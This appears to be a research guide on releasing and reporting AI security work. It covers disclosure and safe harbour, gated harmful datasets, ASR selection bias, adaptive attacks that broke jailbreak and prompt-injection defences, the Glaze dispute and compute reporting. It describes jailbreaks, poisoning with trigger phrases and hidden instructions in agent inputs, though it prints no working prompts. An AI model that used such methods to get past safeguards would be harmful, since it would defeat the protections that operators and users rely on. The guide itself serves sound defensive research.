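Researchers are more likely to notify a developer if they don't expect a lawsuit or a ban. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, warned that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who expose flaws in their systems. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) cites terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which a company could read as covering many ordinary attack experiments. It recommends that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the companies' rules of engagement.

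Stanford HAI describes a proposal for a standard report card for AI flaws, modelled on those in software security. The report card would make it easier for a company to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The proposal also calls for protecting researchers from punitive account bans as well as lawsuits. A researcher who loses access to a hosted model can't finish the experiment.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is less clear how it applies to research on a model's unwanted answers.

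To fill this gap, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January. According to its guidance page, the protection covers testing a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. An organisation that adopts it treats good-faith research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The work must avoid harming anyone, and the researcher must use the results mainly to improve safety or security.

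Each organisation has to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes. The guidance covers legal action but doesn't mention account bans, and it doesn't specify whether publishing complete attack code counts as using the results to improve security. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct beforehand, so a team that plans to release its code should mention this in its first message to the company.

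### One attack, five questions

Conference rules won't settle most of these decisions, so authors need to think through their own attack. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues found in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) that ethics requirements differ between the four leading security conferences and change from year to year. Some of the researchers they interviewed feared that too many rules would lead authors to have a language model write the ethics section.

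The invented attack from earlier succeeded on 65% of requests to a commercial chatbot and 80% of requests to an open-weight model. Suppose it works through a long conversation in which a program decides what to send next.

*Can the flaw be fixed?* The chatbot's developer can probably fix it at least partly, so the team saves the chatbot's outputs, notifies the developer and sets a publication date, say 90 days later. The team also tells the open-weight model's publisher, who may be able to improve the next version, but delaying publication won't fix the copies already in use.

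*Is the method already public?* Withholding the code would achieve very little if an equally effective attack on the same models were already available to download. It could keep something from attackers if nobody has published the code's way of steering the conversation, even if similar attacks are well known.

The team can measure how hard an attack is to rebuild by giving a strong AI agent the draft paper without the code and testing what it builds. This is quick, since Fang and colleagues' system took about half an hour per attack. If the rebuilt attack succeeds on 60% of requests to the chatbot, withholding the code will mainly inconvenience honest researchers. If it succeeds on only 10%, withholding the code will delay misuse, though perhaps only until a better agent comes out.

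The severity of the harm depends on what the models can do once they stop refusing. Someone with the relevant expertise should read a sample of the answers and compare them with what is already easy to find. An 80% attack success rate matters much less if the open-weight model only repeats what is in an encyclopedia than if it gives real help with a weapon.

People checking the 65% figure mostly need the saved outputs, because the chatbot will have changed. Anyone checking the 80% figure or building a defence needs the attack code itself. There may be only a few dozen such groups, so the team could grant each one access on request, provided it answers promptly.

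The decision in this case depends on severity. If the open-weight model's answers add little to what anyone can look up, the team should publish all the code after 90 days. If the answers would help someone cause serious harm, the team should publish the paper and the scoring code, have an artifact committee run the attack, and give the attack code only to researchers whose identity and purpose the team has checked. The team should then repeat the rebuilding test every few months and release the code if agents can produce an equally good version from the paper, because by then the restriction would mostly keep out people who want to check the result.

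## How should harmful or adversarial datasets be released?

Researchers can usually publish lists of harmful requests, because most contain nothing an attacker couldn't write in an afternoon. The model's answers are better candidates for restricted access, since they may give an attacker real help and only people checking the scores need to read them.

### Five kinds of data

Most harmful requests name a harm without helping anyone to cause it. Researchers reproducing a result need the exact wording, because a model may refuse one phrasing and answer another. *ClearHarm* releases 179 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a starting point for evaluating catastrophic misuse, and encourages others to build larger sets.

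Questions that only an expert could write are riskier to release. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests what models know about biological, chemical and cyber weapons with 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and its file includes the correct answers. The team therefore asked about early steps, neighbouring topics or single components instead of the most dangerous knowledge. Experts removed questions they considered sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped review the set against US export controls. Asking indirectly makes the results less informative. A model that scores badly probably lacks the dangerous knowledge, but a model may score well and still be unable to help anyone build a weapon.

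Optimised adversarial prompts are requests that a person or program has altered until a model answers them. To rerun an experiment with them, researchers need the exact text of each prompt and the name of the model on which it was developed. If a team publishes only its search program, others cannot repeat a transfer experiment exactly. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) releases its code and ordinary prompts, but restricts jailbreak templates that others could abuse, or withholds them if the risk outweighs the benefit.

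To check an attack success rate (ASR), a second team needs all the model's outputs, including those from failed attacks, with the judge's verdict on each. The public version can omit the text and keep the verdicts, which are enough to recalculate the ASR. Approved readers can get the full text and redo the judging. For example, ClearHarm's requests are open, but *JBRL robustness eval*, which includes successful jailbreak answers to them, is restricted. People who want access must share their contact details and agree to use it solely for evaluating and improving safety.

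Researchers can sometimes design experiments to produce less dangerous outputs. *AgentHarm* (2024) tests whether AI agents will carry out malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, but gives them simulated tools that don't contact real people or send real emails. The logs should therefore be safer to share than those of an agent on the open internet.

Altered and generated images can be harmful in themselves, and they raise enough separate problems to need their own discussion below.

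Poisoned training data contains examples that an attacker plants so that a model learns something its developer didn't intend, such as misbehaving whenever it sees a certain phrase. To repeat the experiment, other researchers need the planted examples, the exact version of the clean data and the proportions in which the two were mixed. Authors can leave out the clean data if others can download it. They can also often replace the harmful behaviour with a harmless one. A phrase that makes the model print a nonsense word shows much the same weakness as one that makes it write malware, although the harmless behaviour may be easier to plant because safety training doesn't discourage it. The main danger is that somebody finds the file without its instructions and trains on it by accident, so authors should label every record as poisoned, not just the folder.

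### What must the documentation state?

Documentation should start with the source of each item. Chao and colleagues took 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27 from an earlier competition and HarmBench, and wrote the other 55. They record the source beside each request, so a team that developed its attack on AdvBench can drop those 18 and test on the rest.

If authors generated or filtered the data, others need to know how, including how many items each step removed. Duplicates are easy to overlook. AdvBench contains more than 500 requests, several dozen of which amount to asking how to build a bomb. *HarmBench* (2024), another standard set of harmful requests, counts only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench. If a model treats all versions of a request alike, 500 requests provide little more information than 58, and the 95% interval around an ASR of 50% is about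 13 percentage points either way instead of 4.

For labels, authors should state how many people labelled each item and how often they agreed. Three experts labelled 200 jailbreak answers for JailbreakBench and agreed about 95% of the time. That figure means less if nearly all the answers belong in one category. Suppose two people each label 90% of answers harmful, but choose at random which ones. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

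kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 95% observed agreement, kappa is 0.72 in this example but would be 0.90 if half the answers were harmful. Authors can publish each person's labels, as Chao and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

The documentation also has to separate the examples used to develop an attack from those used to test it. HarmBench has 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or defence on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. JailbreakBench similarly forbids submitted attacks and defences from using its judge, which stops them from adapting to the judge's mistakes.

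Near-copies can undermine a dataset split if they land in different parts. AgentHarm's 440 tasks are four versions each of 110 basic tasks. If the team had randomly put 10% of the tasks in the development set, about 27% of the remaining tasks would have had at least one other version there. The three parts have 44, 264 and 132 tasks, all multiples of four, which suggests that the team kept all four versions of each task together.

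A dataset needs a version number because authors often correct it after release. According to the Center for AI Safety's project page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, an update in April 2024 reduced the dataset to 3,668 questions. The maintainers removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. WMDP scores from before and after the update therefore come from different sets of questions.

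Finally, the licence has to fit the release method. Restricting access achieves little if the licence lets approved users repost the data. Authors may also lack the right to share a commercial model's outputs. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves raw model responses out of the public package by default until its team has reviewed the terms for redistributing them. This delay is reasonable, but a hosted model may become unavailable before the responses are released.

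### When the dataset contains only the successes

Suppose a team writes 1,000 prompts, tries them on model A and keeps the 200 that work. It publishes those 200 as a test set and then runs them on model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 200 selected prompts | 200 (100%) | 120 (60%) |
| Successes among the 800 rejected prompts | 0 (0%) | 40 (5%) |
| Successes among all 1,000 prompts | 200 (20%) | 160 (16%) |

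Models A and B are nearly equally vulnerable across all 1,000 prompts, but model A looks far more vulnerable on the published set. Someone who writes new prompts in the same way should expect about 20% of them to work on model A, not 100% as in the published set. A reader who has only the 200 published prompts can't work out the success rates for the full 1,000.

Selection also skews results when the same team retests model A. If the output involves some randomness, a few of the 200 prompts will have worked by luck and will fail next time. In the extreme case where every prompt has a 20% chance of success on each try, only about 40 of the 200 would succeed again. A team that added a useless defence between the two tests would see the ASR fall from 100% to about 20% and might credit the defence. Retesting the undefended model alongside the defended one would reveal the mistake.

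The simplest remedy is to publish all 1,000 prompts with their results. If that is too risky, authors can report the number of candidates and the ASR before filtering. They can also split the candidates at random before trying any, develop the attack on one half, and report the ASR on all of the other half.

Filtering for success can still be useful, for example to build a difficult test with little effort. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which measures harmful actions by coding agents, keeps the 150 candidate groups with the highest quality scores. Its team then tested agents that were not used to build it. This avoids the unfairness to model A, but the 150 groups, which come from 97 source tasks, were still selected as strong cases, so the results don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

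Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* evaluation did more to avoid the problem. Ten full-time testers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any particular model, and the person who chose the final 1,000 had not seen any model's responses. The team also excluded 212 practice prompts. The eight models listed gave seriously harmful responses to between 8 and 67 of the 1,000 prompts. These rates are low for an attack, but more informative than 100% on a filtered set. Some bias may remain, because the testers had done most of their training on three models, two of which are in the ranking.

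### What happened after JailbreakBench published its prompts?

JailbreakBench requires anyone who submits an attack to include the adversarial prompts. It stores each submission with the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries. Chao and colleagues justified making all this public by arguing that the code for most jailbreaks was already available, that search engines provided most of the information the prompts could extract, and that developers could train their models to resist the published prompts.

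In a small test that bears on the second reason, a member of HarmBench's team spent ten minutes on Google looking for what each of 20 AdvBench requests asked for, and found it for half of them. When the requests came with specific context, such as a document to work from, the searcher found it for none of the 20. The argument is therefore reasonable for simple requests like most of those in JailbreakBench, but not for detailed ones.

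One set of prompts largely stopped working after the release. Chao and colleagues used GCG, the automated search described earlier, to develop prompts on the open-weight model Vicuna, then tried them on OpenAI's models. In March 2024, the attack success rate was 34% on GPT-3.5 and 1% on GPT-4. They later noted that the rate on the GPT models had fallen to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches". The fall must have been on GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 started at 1%.

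With 100 requests, a drop from 34% to 5% is too large to be chance. A patch is a plausible explanation, but Chao and colleagues didn't test it, and OpenAI could have changed something else. The researchers had named the exact snapshot, which evidently didn't guarantee the same behaviour. They had also sent the prompts to leading AI companies before publication, so even if OpenAI patched the model, it may have been acting on that private warning. The case is therefore weak evidence that prompts must be public before developers will fix anything.

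HarmBench's results for two snapshots of GPT-3.5 fit the patching explanation. Well-known jailbreak templates written by people had an ASR of 24.5% on the June 2023 snapshot and 2.8% on the November one. Over the same period, the ASR rose from 21.3% to 33.0% for plain harmful requests, and from 38.9% to 42.5% for prompts that the team had developed with GCG on other models. The newer snapshot was better at resisting the well-known templates but was no safer in general.

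Stored prompts can easily mislead later researchers. Suppose a new attack scores 20% on today's GPT-3.5. GCG once scored 34% and its stored prompts now score 5%, but neither figure is a fair baseline for the new attack. A fair comparison requires running the GCG search again and testing both attacks in the same week. Chao and colleagues list testing a model or defence only against the stored prompts as an unsuitable use of the benchmark.

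The stored prompts are still good for checking the original result on Vicuna, which anyone can run unchanged. They can also help monitor changes to hosted models. A team could publish a random half of its prompts and keep the rest private. If the published half's success rate on a hosted model later fell to 5% while the private half's stayed at 34%, the developer had probably blocked particular prompts. If both fell, the fix was more general.

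### Releasing part of a dataset

Several recent datasets include a permanently private part. AgentHarm has a public test set with 60% of its tasks, a development set with 10% and a private test set with 30%. Scale AI has published 500 of the more than 1,010 prompts in FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety. If a model does much better on the public part than on the private one, its developer may have trained on the public part. But AgentHarm's private tasks come from only about 33 basic ones, so a gap of a few percentage points would mean little. Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs the private test.

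A prompt stops being private once researchers send it to a company's ordinary service, because the company can then store it. AgentHarm ran its private tasks on its own deployment of the models on Microsoft's cloud service, which didn't share the inputs with the models' developers. Few academic teams could do this for every commercial model they want to test.

Public files can include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when they filter training data. AgentHarm's repository has one. Canary strings are easy to add, but they only work if developers filter for them and people who copy the data keep them. They also conflict with JailbreakBench's aim of having developers train on its prompts, although prompts used for training don't remain a fair test for long.

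Access controls vary in strictness. To request WMDP's collection of biology papers, applicants give their names, affiliations and collaborators on a CAIS & SecureBio form, which forbids sharing the data with anyone else. Applicants who have heard nothing after 24 hours can write to a named address, which makes the arrangement practical for another team trying to reproduce the work. Some of WMDP's other files have a password printed beside the download link, which may keep out automated collection but won't stop a person from downloading them.

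CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page shows about 25,700 downloads for the questions and 565 for the biology papers, which are riskier and gated behind a form. The form may have put some people off, but the gap suggests that most users never needed the papers, so gating them was a small inconvenience for the field.

Other teams release some parts of their data openly and restrict others. *AuditRepairBench* (2026) has a small open subset, with controlled access to the full records. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) describes a separate licence for each level of access to its adversarial templates. *AutoRed* (2025) requires users to accept a responsible-use policy, and its team also filtered out unsafe or illegal content. If a team filters its data after the experiment, the public set will give a different ASR from the one in the paper, so authors should report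 the ASR for both the filtered and unfiltered sets.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file changes the code, so comparing hashes helps to show whether two people have the same file. *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024), a 10.4-gigabyte archive of test prompts and results, comes with a hash so users can check that their copy is complete. The archive's description also mentions what is missing, including the logs for text requests. Authors can publish a hash of data they withhold, and anyone who later gets access can confirm that the data hasn't changed. If the data is a short prompt, an outsider could guess the wording and test the guess against the hash. Adding a secret random string to the prompt before calculating the hash prevents this.

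HarmBench also uses hashes to test whether models reproduce copyrighted text. It compares hashes of overlapping passages from the original with hashes of the model's output, using a method that tolerates small differences. Another team could run this check using the hashes instead of a copy of the text.

If the items are already public, authors can publish a list of identifiers. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does this for items from two existing benchmarks. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of news reports about AI incidents, provides identifiers and extracted facts for restricted articles, and users have to get the full text from the publisher. Publishing identifiers avoids copying risky or copyrighted material, but an identifier stops working if the original disappears and may point to the wrong content if the original changes. The list should also name the dataset version,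 because datasets can be revised, as WMDP was.

A generation script is the weakest substitute for the files. If the script relies on a hosted language model, it may produce different requests each time, and none at all once the model is withdrawn. A script also can't capture human choices. AgentHarm reports that language models wrote unrealistic tasks, so people wrote all of them by hand. A script works best for data that a fixed program makes from an open source, and even then a hash of the expected output is worth including.

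### Images

A fake nude picture of a real person can hurt that person every time somebody copies it, while the written request for the picture does little harm by itself. AutoRed's team answered a question about safeguards. Under the guidelines printed with that question, researchers who release scraped datasets should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images, but they decide for themselves what is unsafe.

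Authors can often publish the prompt, seed, model version and settings for each generated picture instead of the picture itself. To check a regenerated picture, a perceptual hash is more suitable than an ordinary one because it stays similar for pictures that look similar. A different graphics processor may change a few pixels, which would change an ordinary hash completely. Authors should also publish each classifier's score for every picture, so that others can recalculate the attack success rate without seeing the pictures.

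Researchers who study copied styles or memorised training pictures rarely own the artworks they test, which makes releasing their datasets difficult. They can identify each work, say where they got it, and describe any cropping or resizing. If the attack makes small changes to a picture, they can release only the changes, which another team can apply to its own copy of the original. Using pictures whose copyright has expired is legally simpler but may change the result, because a model was probably trained on thousands of copies of a famous old painting and perhaps only a few works by a living illustrator.

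The safest faces to release are those of volunteers who have agreed to publication, or of invented people. Invented faces can't be used to test whether a model can imitate someone it saw in training. For that test, authors can restrict access to the pictures and publish the scores. Blurring the faces protects people but prevents anyone from checking the likeness. If volunteers later withdraw, readers can recalculate the attack success rate without their pictures, provided the authors published a result for each picture.

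Some material is illegal even to possess. The clearest example is sexual imagery of children, which is a crime to possess in many countries, and in some even when it is computer-generated. A researcher's good intentions may be no defence. Restricting access doesn't solve this, because the authors would still hold the material. Releasing a recipe doesn't solve it either, because anyone who followed it would produce more. Researchers need legal advice before they run the experiment, since an attack aimed at adult nudity could produce such images by accident. A safer experiment tests only whether a text filter blocks the request and stops before the model generates an image, but the resulting ASR isn't comparable with one based on generated images.

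## What must a defence paper release so that others can attack it?

A defence paper needs to release enough for others to attack the defence as it was tested, knowing how it works. That usually means the protected model, the complete code and settings, and a record of the researchers' own attempts to break it. Some developers withhold these to make attacks harder. Outsiders can still break a defence without them, but a failed attempt is then little evidence that the defence works.

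### Why a defence has more to prove

One well-documented success is enough to support an attack paper's claim that something can happen, but a defence paper claims that attacks fail, including attacks its authors never tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that experiments can't prove a defence robust; researchers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

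A defence can still be breakable after a long run of failed attacks. If 1,000 independent, equally likely attempts to break it all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,000 attempts.

Attackers also change their methods. The hypothetical defence from the first section cut an attack success rate (ASR) from 65% to 15%, but that attack predates the defence. An attacker who has studied the defence might get the rate back up to 60%. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

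Testing defences this way comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In their 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to run adaptive attacks on their own defences and to release their code and trained models. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors broke 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the defences' authors had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

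### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three of the defences add or rearrange instructions, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two rely on something hidden from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, which retrains the model, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

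The testers' access varied between defences. For some, they had the model's parameters or the probabilities it gave to particular words, which usually requires running the model oneself. One automated attacker also received the methods section of each defence's paper. For the filters, the attacker saw each verdict and its confidence score. One filter, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary, so the team tested it through its outputs.

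The team also measured how much knowing about one defence, MELON, helped an attacker. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search reached an ASR of 76% without that knowledge and 95% with the paper and the implementation. The test covered only one defence on one model and didn't separate the effect of the paper from that of the code. But it suggests that a defence can look stronger than it is when outsiders who know little about it do the evaluation, and that secrecy would not have made MELON secure.

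The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent uses tools such as email while an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the test.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
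| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect under the fixed attack. On another model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so any defence would have shown a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time. A defence paper therefore has to report how well the same attacks work on the undefended model.

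Nasr and colleagues write that the defences based on instructions made models no more robust, but one of them, Spotlighting, cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With about 80 test scenarios, that gap is too large to come from the choice of scenarios, though the search results vary a lot between runs. The team expects a bigger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

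The team also chose the 12 defences for variety rather than at random, and left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Those designs suit fewer tasks, but the attacks would have been bound to fail against them in most of the test scenarios. The results show that low published attack success rates are poor evidence of robustness, not that every defence fails.

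Other teams can't repeat some of these attacks exactly, because the attacker was a closed model without safety training. This matters less than being unable to reproduce a defence, because anyone who has the defence can test a successful prompt without knowing how the attacking team found it.

### What outsiders need

If a defence involves retraining, outsiders need the retrained weights. They could train their own version from the paper's description, but if they broke it, the original authors could reply that the new version was faulty. For a defence that wraps around an existing model, the wrapper's code and the exact snapshot of the model are enough.

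The code has to include every filter, system prompt and threshold. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 it blocks 95% of attacks and 20% of harmless requests, while at 0.9 it blocks 60% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Authors who don't state the threshold could report the 95% from one experiment and the 1% from another, although no single threshold achieves both.

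Authors therefore need to measure the harm to ordinary use at the same settings they use to measure the ASR. Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking so much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Authors should also publish their own adaptive attacks, including the failed ones, and state how many attempts they allowed. Nasr and colleagues let their search make up to 800 queries for each scenario. Successful searches needed a median of 13 queries to find a first working prompt against undefended Gemini, and 110 against MELON on GPT-5 Mini. Defence authors who stopped after ten queries would have missed most of these successes and could have wrongly concluded that their defence was strong.

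Releasing the evaluation code matters as much as releasing the defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a defence for image classifiers accepted at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. A bug in the evaluation code hid the information that attacks use to find a weakness. When Carlini corrected one line, Sabre's accuracy on attacked images fell to 0%. Someone working only from the paper might also have broken Sabre, but could hardly have found out why the published figure was wrong.

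Sabre responded by changing the defence and adding a component that the paper hadn't described. Carlini then found a second bug, and correcting another line reduced accuracy to below the baseline's. Authors may improve a defence, but they should keep the published version available and give the new one its own version number, so that readers can tell which version a later attack has broken.

Finally, people need an easy way to try a defence by hand. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 managed 75%, so much of the advantage came from having many people. Few of them would have taken part if they had first needed to install a research repository and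 find a suitable GPU. The team therefore asks authors to release their code and provide a simple way to send prompts to the defended model.

### How many published defences can anyone still run?

The best count covers defences for image classifiers, not generative models. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. They searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years on a large preprint site and found 1,652 that seemed to propose such a defence. After removing papers without public code, they chose 211 that were clearly defences and differed enough from one another.

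Carlini and colleagues got the code working for 46 of the 211 papers (22%). Most of the rest still didn't run after a few hours' work, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions for installing it or training the model. This makes the papers' claims hard to challenge, though Carlini and colleagues stress that it doesn't make the papers wrong.

The 22% is close to the share of older security artifacts that Olszewski and colleagues could reproduce, but here the code only had to run, and some working versions came from other researchers instead of the original authors. Dividing 46 by 1,652 doesn't give a meaningful rate either, because the team dropped many papers for being too similar to others. Defences for language models are newer, so fewer of them will have stopped working because of age so far.

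Code that runs can still be hard to attack. The team's agent broke 75% of 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clear teaching examples, but only 13% of the defences in ordinary research code. Another agent broke 54% of the teaching examples and 21% of the defences in research code. Both agents date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better on both sets. The two sets contain different defences, so messy code may not explain the whole gap, but it plausibly protects some weak defences from scrutiny.

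### The dispute over Glaze

Some defences protect people from generative models. Artists can run Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, on their pictures before posting them online. It makes barely visible changes to each picture (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). These changes are meant to give anyone who trains an image generator on the altered pictures (fine-tuning) a poor imitation of the artist's style.

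The developers say on the Glaze website that they kept the program closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". This is reasonable, because an attacker with the code could see exactly how the program chooses its changes and design a way to undo them. The developers also warn artists that Glaze protects some styles less well than others and is not a permanent solution, since future methods may overcome it. They list two known attacks.

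*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The team ran Mist and Anti-DreamBooth from their original code. Glaze had no public code and its developers couldn't share it, so the team used the released Windows program, version 1.1.1.

Hönig and colleagues imitated ten artists' styles and asked paid viewers to compare each imitation based on protected pictures with one based on unprotected pictures. If viewers preferred the imitation based on protected pictures half the time, the protection had made no difference. For Glaze, viewers did so 30% of the time before the team tried to remove the protection. The team calculated that Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%, although that evaluation had asked viewers a different question.

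The team attributes the gap mainly to small differences between its fine-tuning script and the one Glaze's developers had used. It could compare the two scripts because the developers had shared theirs. The best method for removing the protection used existing image tools, and with it the median across artists was at least 40% for all three programs.

So closed code gave Glaze no obvious advantage over its two open rivals. But the attacks were general methods that didn't depend on any tool's code, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better an attack designed from Glaze's code would have worked. The developers kept the code closed to prevent that kind of attack.

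In their response to the attack by Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's developers confirmed that it significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, but objected that it often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art. They first tested their own version of the attack, built from the paper. The original code, which Hönig and colleagues later sent them, gave a fairer test of Glaze because it produced better pictures, as the developers acknowledged.

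The developers released version 2.1 with changes to resist the attack. They illustrated the improvement with sample pictures, which are harder to interpret than a preference rate across many artists. They also rejected what they took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none, arguing that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too and that artists are suffering harm now.

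Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, replied that Glaze differs from most software because nobody can update a picture after someone has downloaded it. A forger can collect protected pictures, wait for an attack and then train on them. Each day that a weakness goes unannounced, more artists might post pictures they believe are safe. Carlini and his co-authors therefore saw no reason to wait for a fix, though they sent Glaze's developers a draft to check for errors.

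That argument is strong for artists who haven't yet posted their work, but weaker for those who have, because publishing the method may also teach it to forgers who wouldn't have found it themselves. Hönig and colleagues answer that forgers could already have been using the method, since it needs only existing tools and little skill. That is possible, but there is no evidence of how many did.

Under the developers' approach, artists know what the developers report and whatever outsiders can discover by using the program. They learn that the protection is weak if an outside attack succeeds, but if it fails, they can't tell whether the protection is strong or the attacker knew too little about it. Open code would make a failed attack more informative, but it would also help forgers. Individual artists can't find out how well protected they are under either approach. Hönig and colleagues found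 large differences in protection between artists, and none of the three tools lets artists check their own pictures.

Releasing the code later, the usual compromise, works badly for Glaze because pictures altered by an old version may stay online for years. Glaze's developers could instead let a few outside researchers examine the code confidentially. They could also publish the fine-tuning script used to evaluate each version and, with the artists' permission, a test set of original and protected pictures.

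Keeping a defence's code closed does not prevent all tailored attacks. Researchers built LightShed, an attack presented at USENIX Security in 2025, by learning from publicly available protected pictures. They report that it recognised pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the protection, and that it also works against Glaze, a related tool. They share their code only for research, on request by email.

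### Safeguards that companies can't release

A company has a stronger case for keeping the filters around a commercial model private. Anyone with a copy of the filters could test millions of prompts on their own hardware, and the company would see none of them until someone used a working prompt on its model. Publishing the filters may also mean publishing a model that the company sells.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that in June 2026 Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" for its Claude Mythos model. The company described a jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially narrow and not universal. Both statements may be accurate, but readers can't judge the first without knowing how many kinds of request a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal, how many people looked for one, and what access they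 had.

Customers can test a closed safeguard by sending it requests, and this can be enough to break it. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Model Armor had an ASR of 90% on Gemini and 56% on GPT-5 Mini. Such testing is less useful for showing that a filter is strong, because the company can hide the filter's confidence scores, and the silent updates and account bans described earlier can disrupt a test.

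Paid public testing attracts more people. A company that relies on it should keep the same version throughout the test and publish the prize money, the number of participants and attempts, the rule for success, what participants knew and every result. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants weren't told that a defence might be present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which most products would hide. The team recommends that companies give human testers full details of the defences.

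A contest is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how much a defence helps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting, compared with 29% without it. This is probably because the two challenges attracted different people or different numbers of repeated attempts, not because Spotlighting made attacks easier.

Supervised access comes closest to open release. A few outside researchers would work on the company's computers with the filter's code, thresholds and scores, and could run adaptive attacks without taking copies away. If they had enough time and computing power, their failure to break the filter would be stronger evidence of its security than a customer's failure. The main weakness is that the company chooses the testers and may control what they publish. It could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to let them report any successful attack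 after a fixed period, and by publishing that agreement and stating exactly which version they tested.

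## How should the cost of an attack run on one GPU be measured and reported?

Authors should report an attack's compute in GPU-hours and name the GPU, rather than state only that all experiments ran on one GPU. If they know the model's size, they should also report the compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which don't depend on the hardware. They should report the compute used to find the attack separately from the compute needed to use it, and state how many targets and failed runs the figures cover.

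### What "one GPU" leaves out

Work described as run on "one GPU" can take hundreds of hours, as two papers from 2026 show. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) chose models that they could attack on a single A100, a common data-centre processor, and used the equivalent of about 450 hours on it. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a less compute-intensive way to train models to resist attacks. Most of their jobs used one GPU, and they estimate about 800 GPU-hours for the whole project.

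Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the costs of three jailbreaks, also with one GPU per job. They report how long a single run took. Multiplying that by the number of models, attacks, test sets and repetitions gives a total of very roughly 500 to 1,600 GPU-hours. All three teams could reasonably have described their compute as "one GPU", but the same description would fit a single attack that took about an hour.

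GPU-hours mean little without the GPU model. He et al. ran their jobs on three kinds of GPU, depending on which was free. The fastest, an H200, has more than five times the peak speed of the slowest, an RTX A6000, so another team can't tell from "800 GPU-hours" how long the project would take on its own machines.

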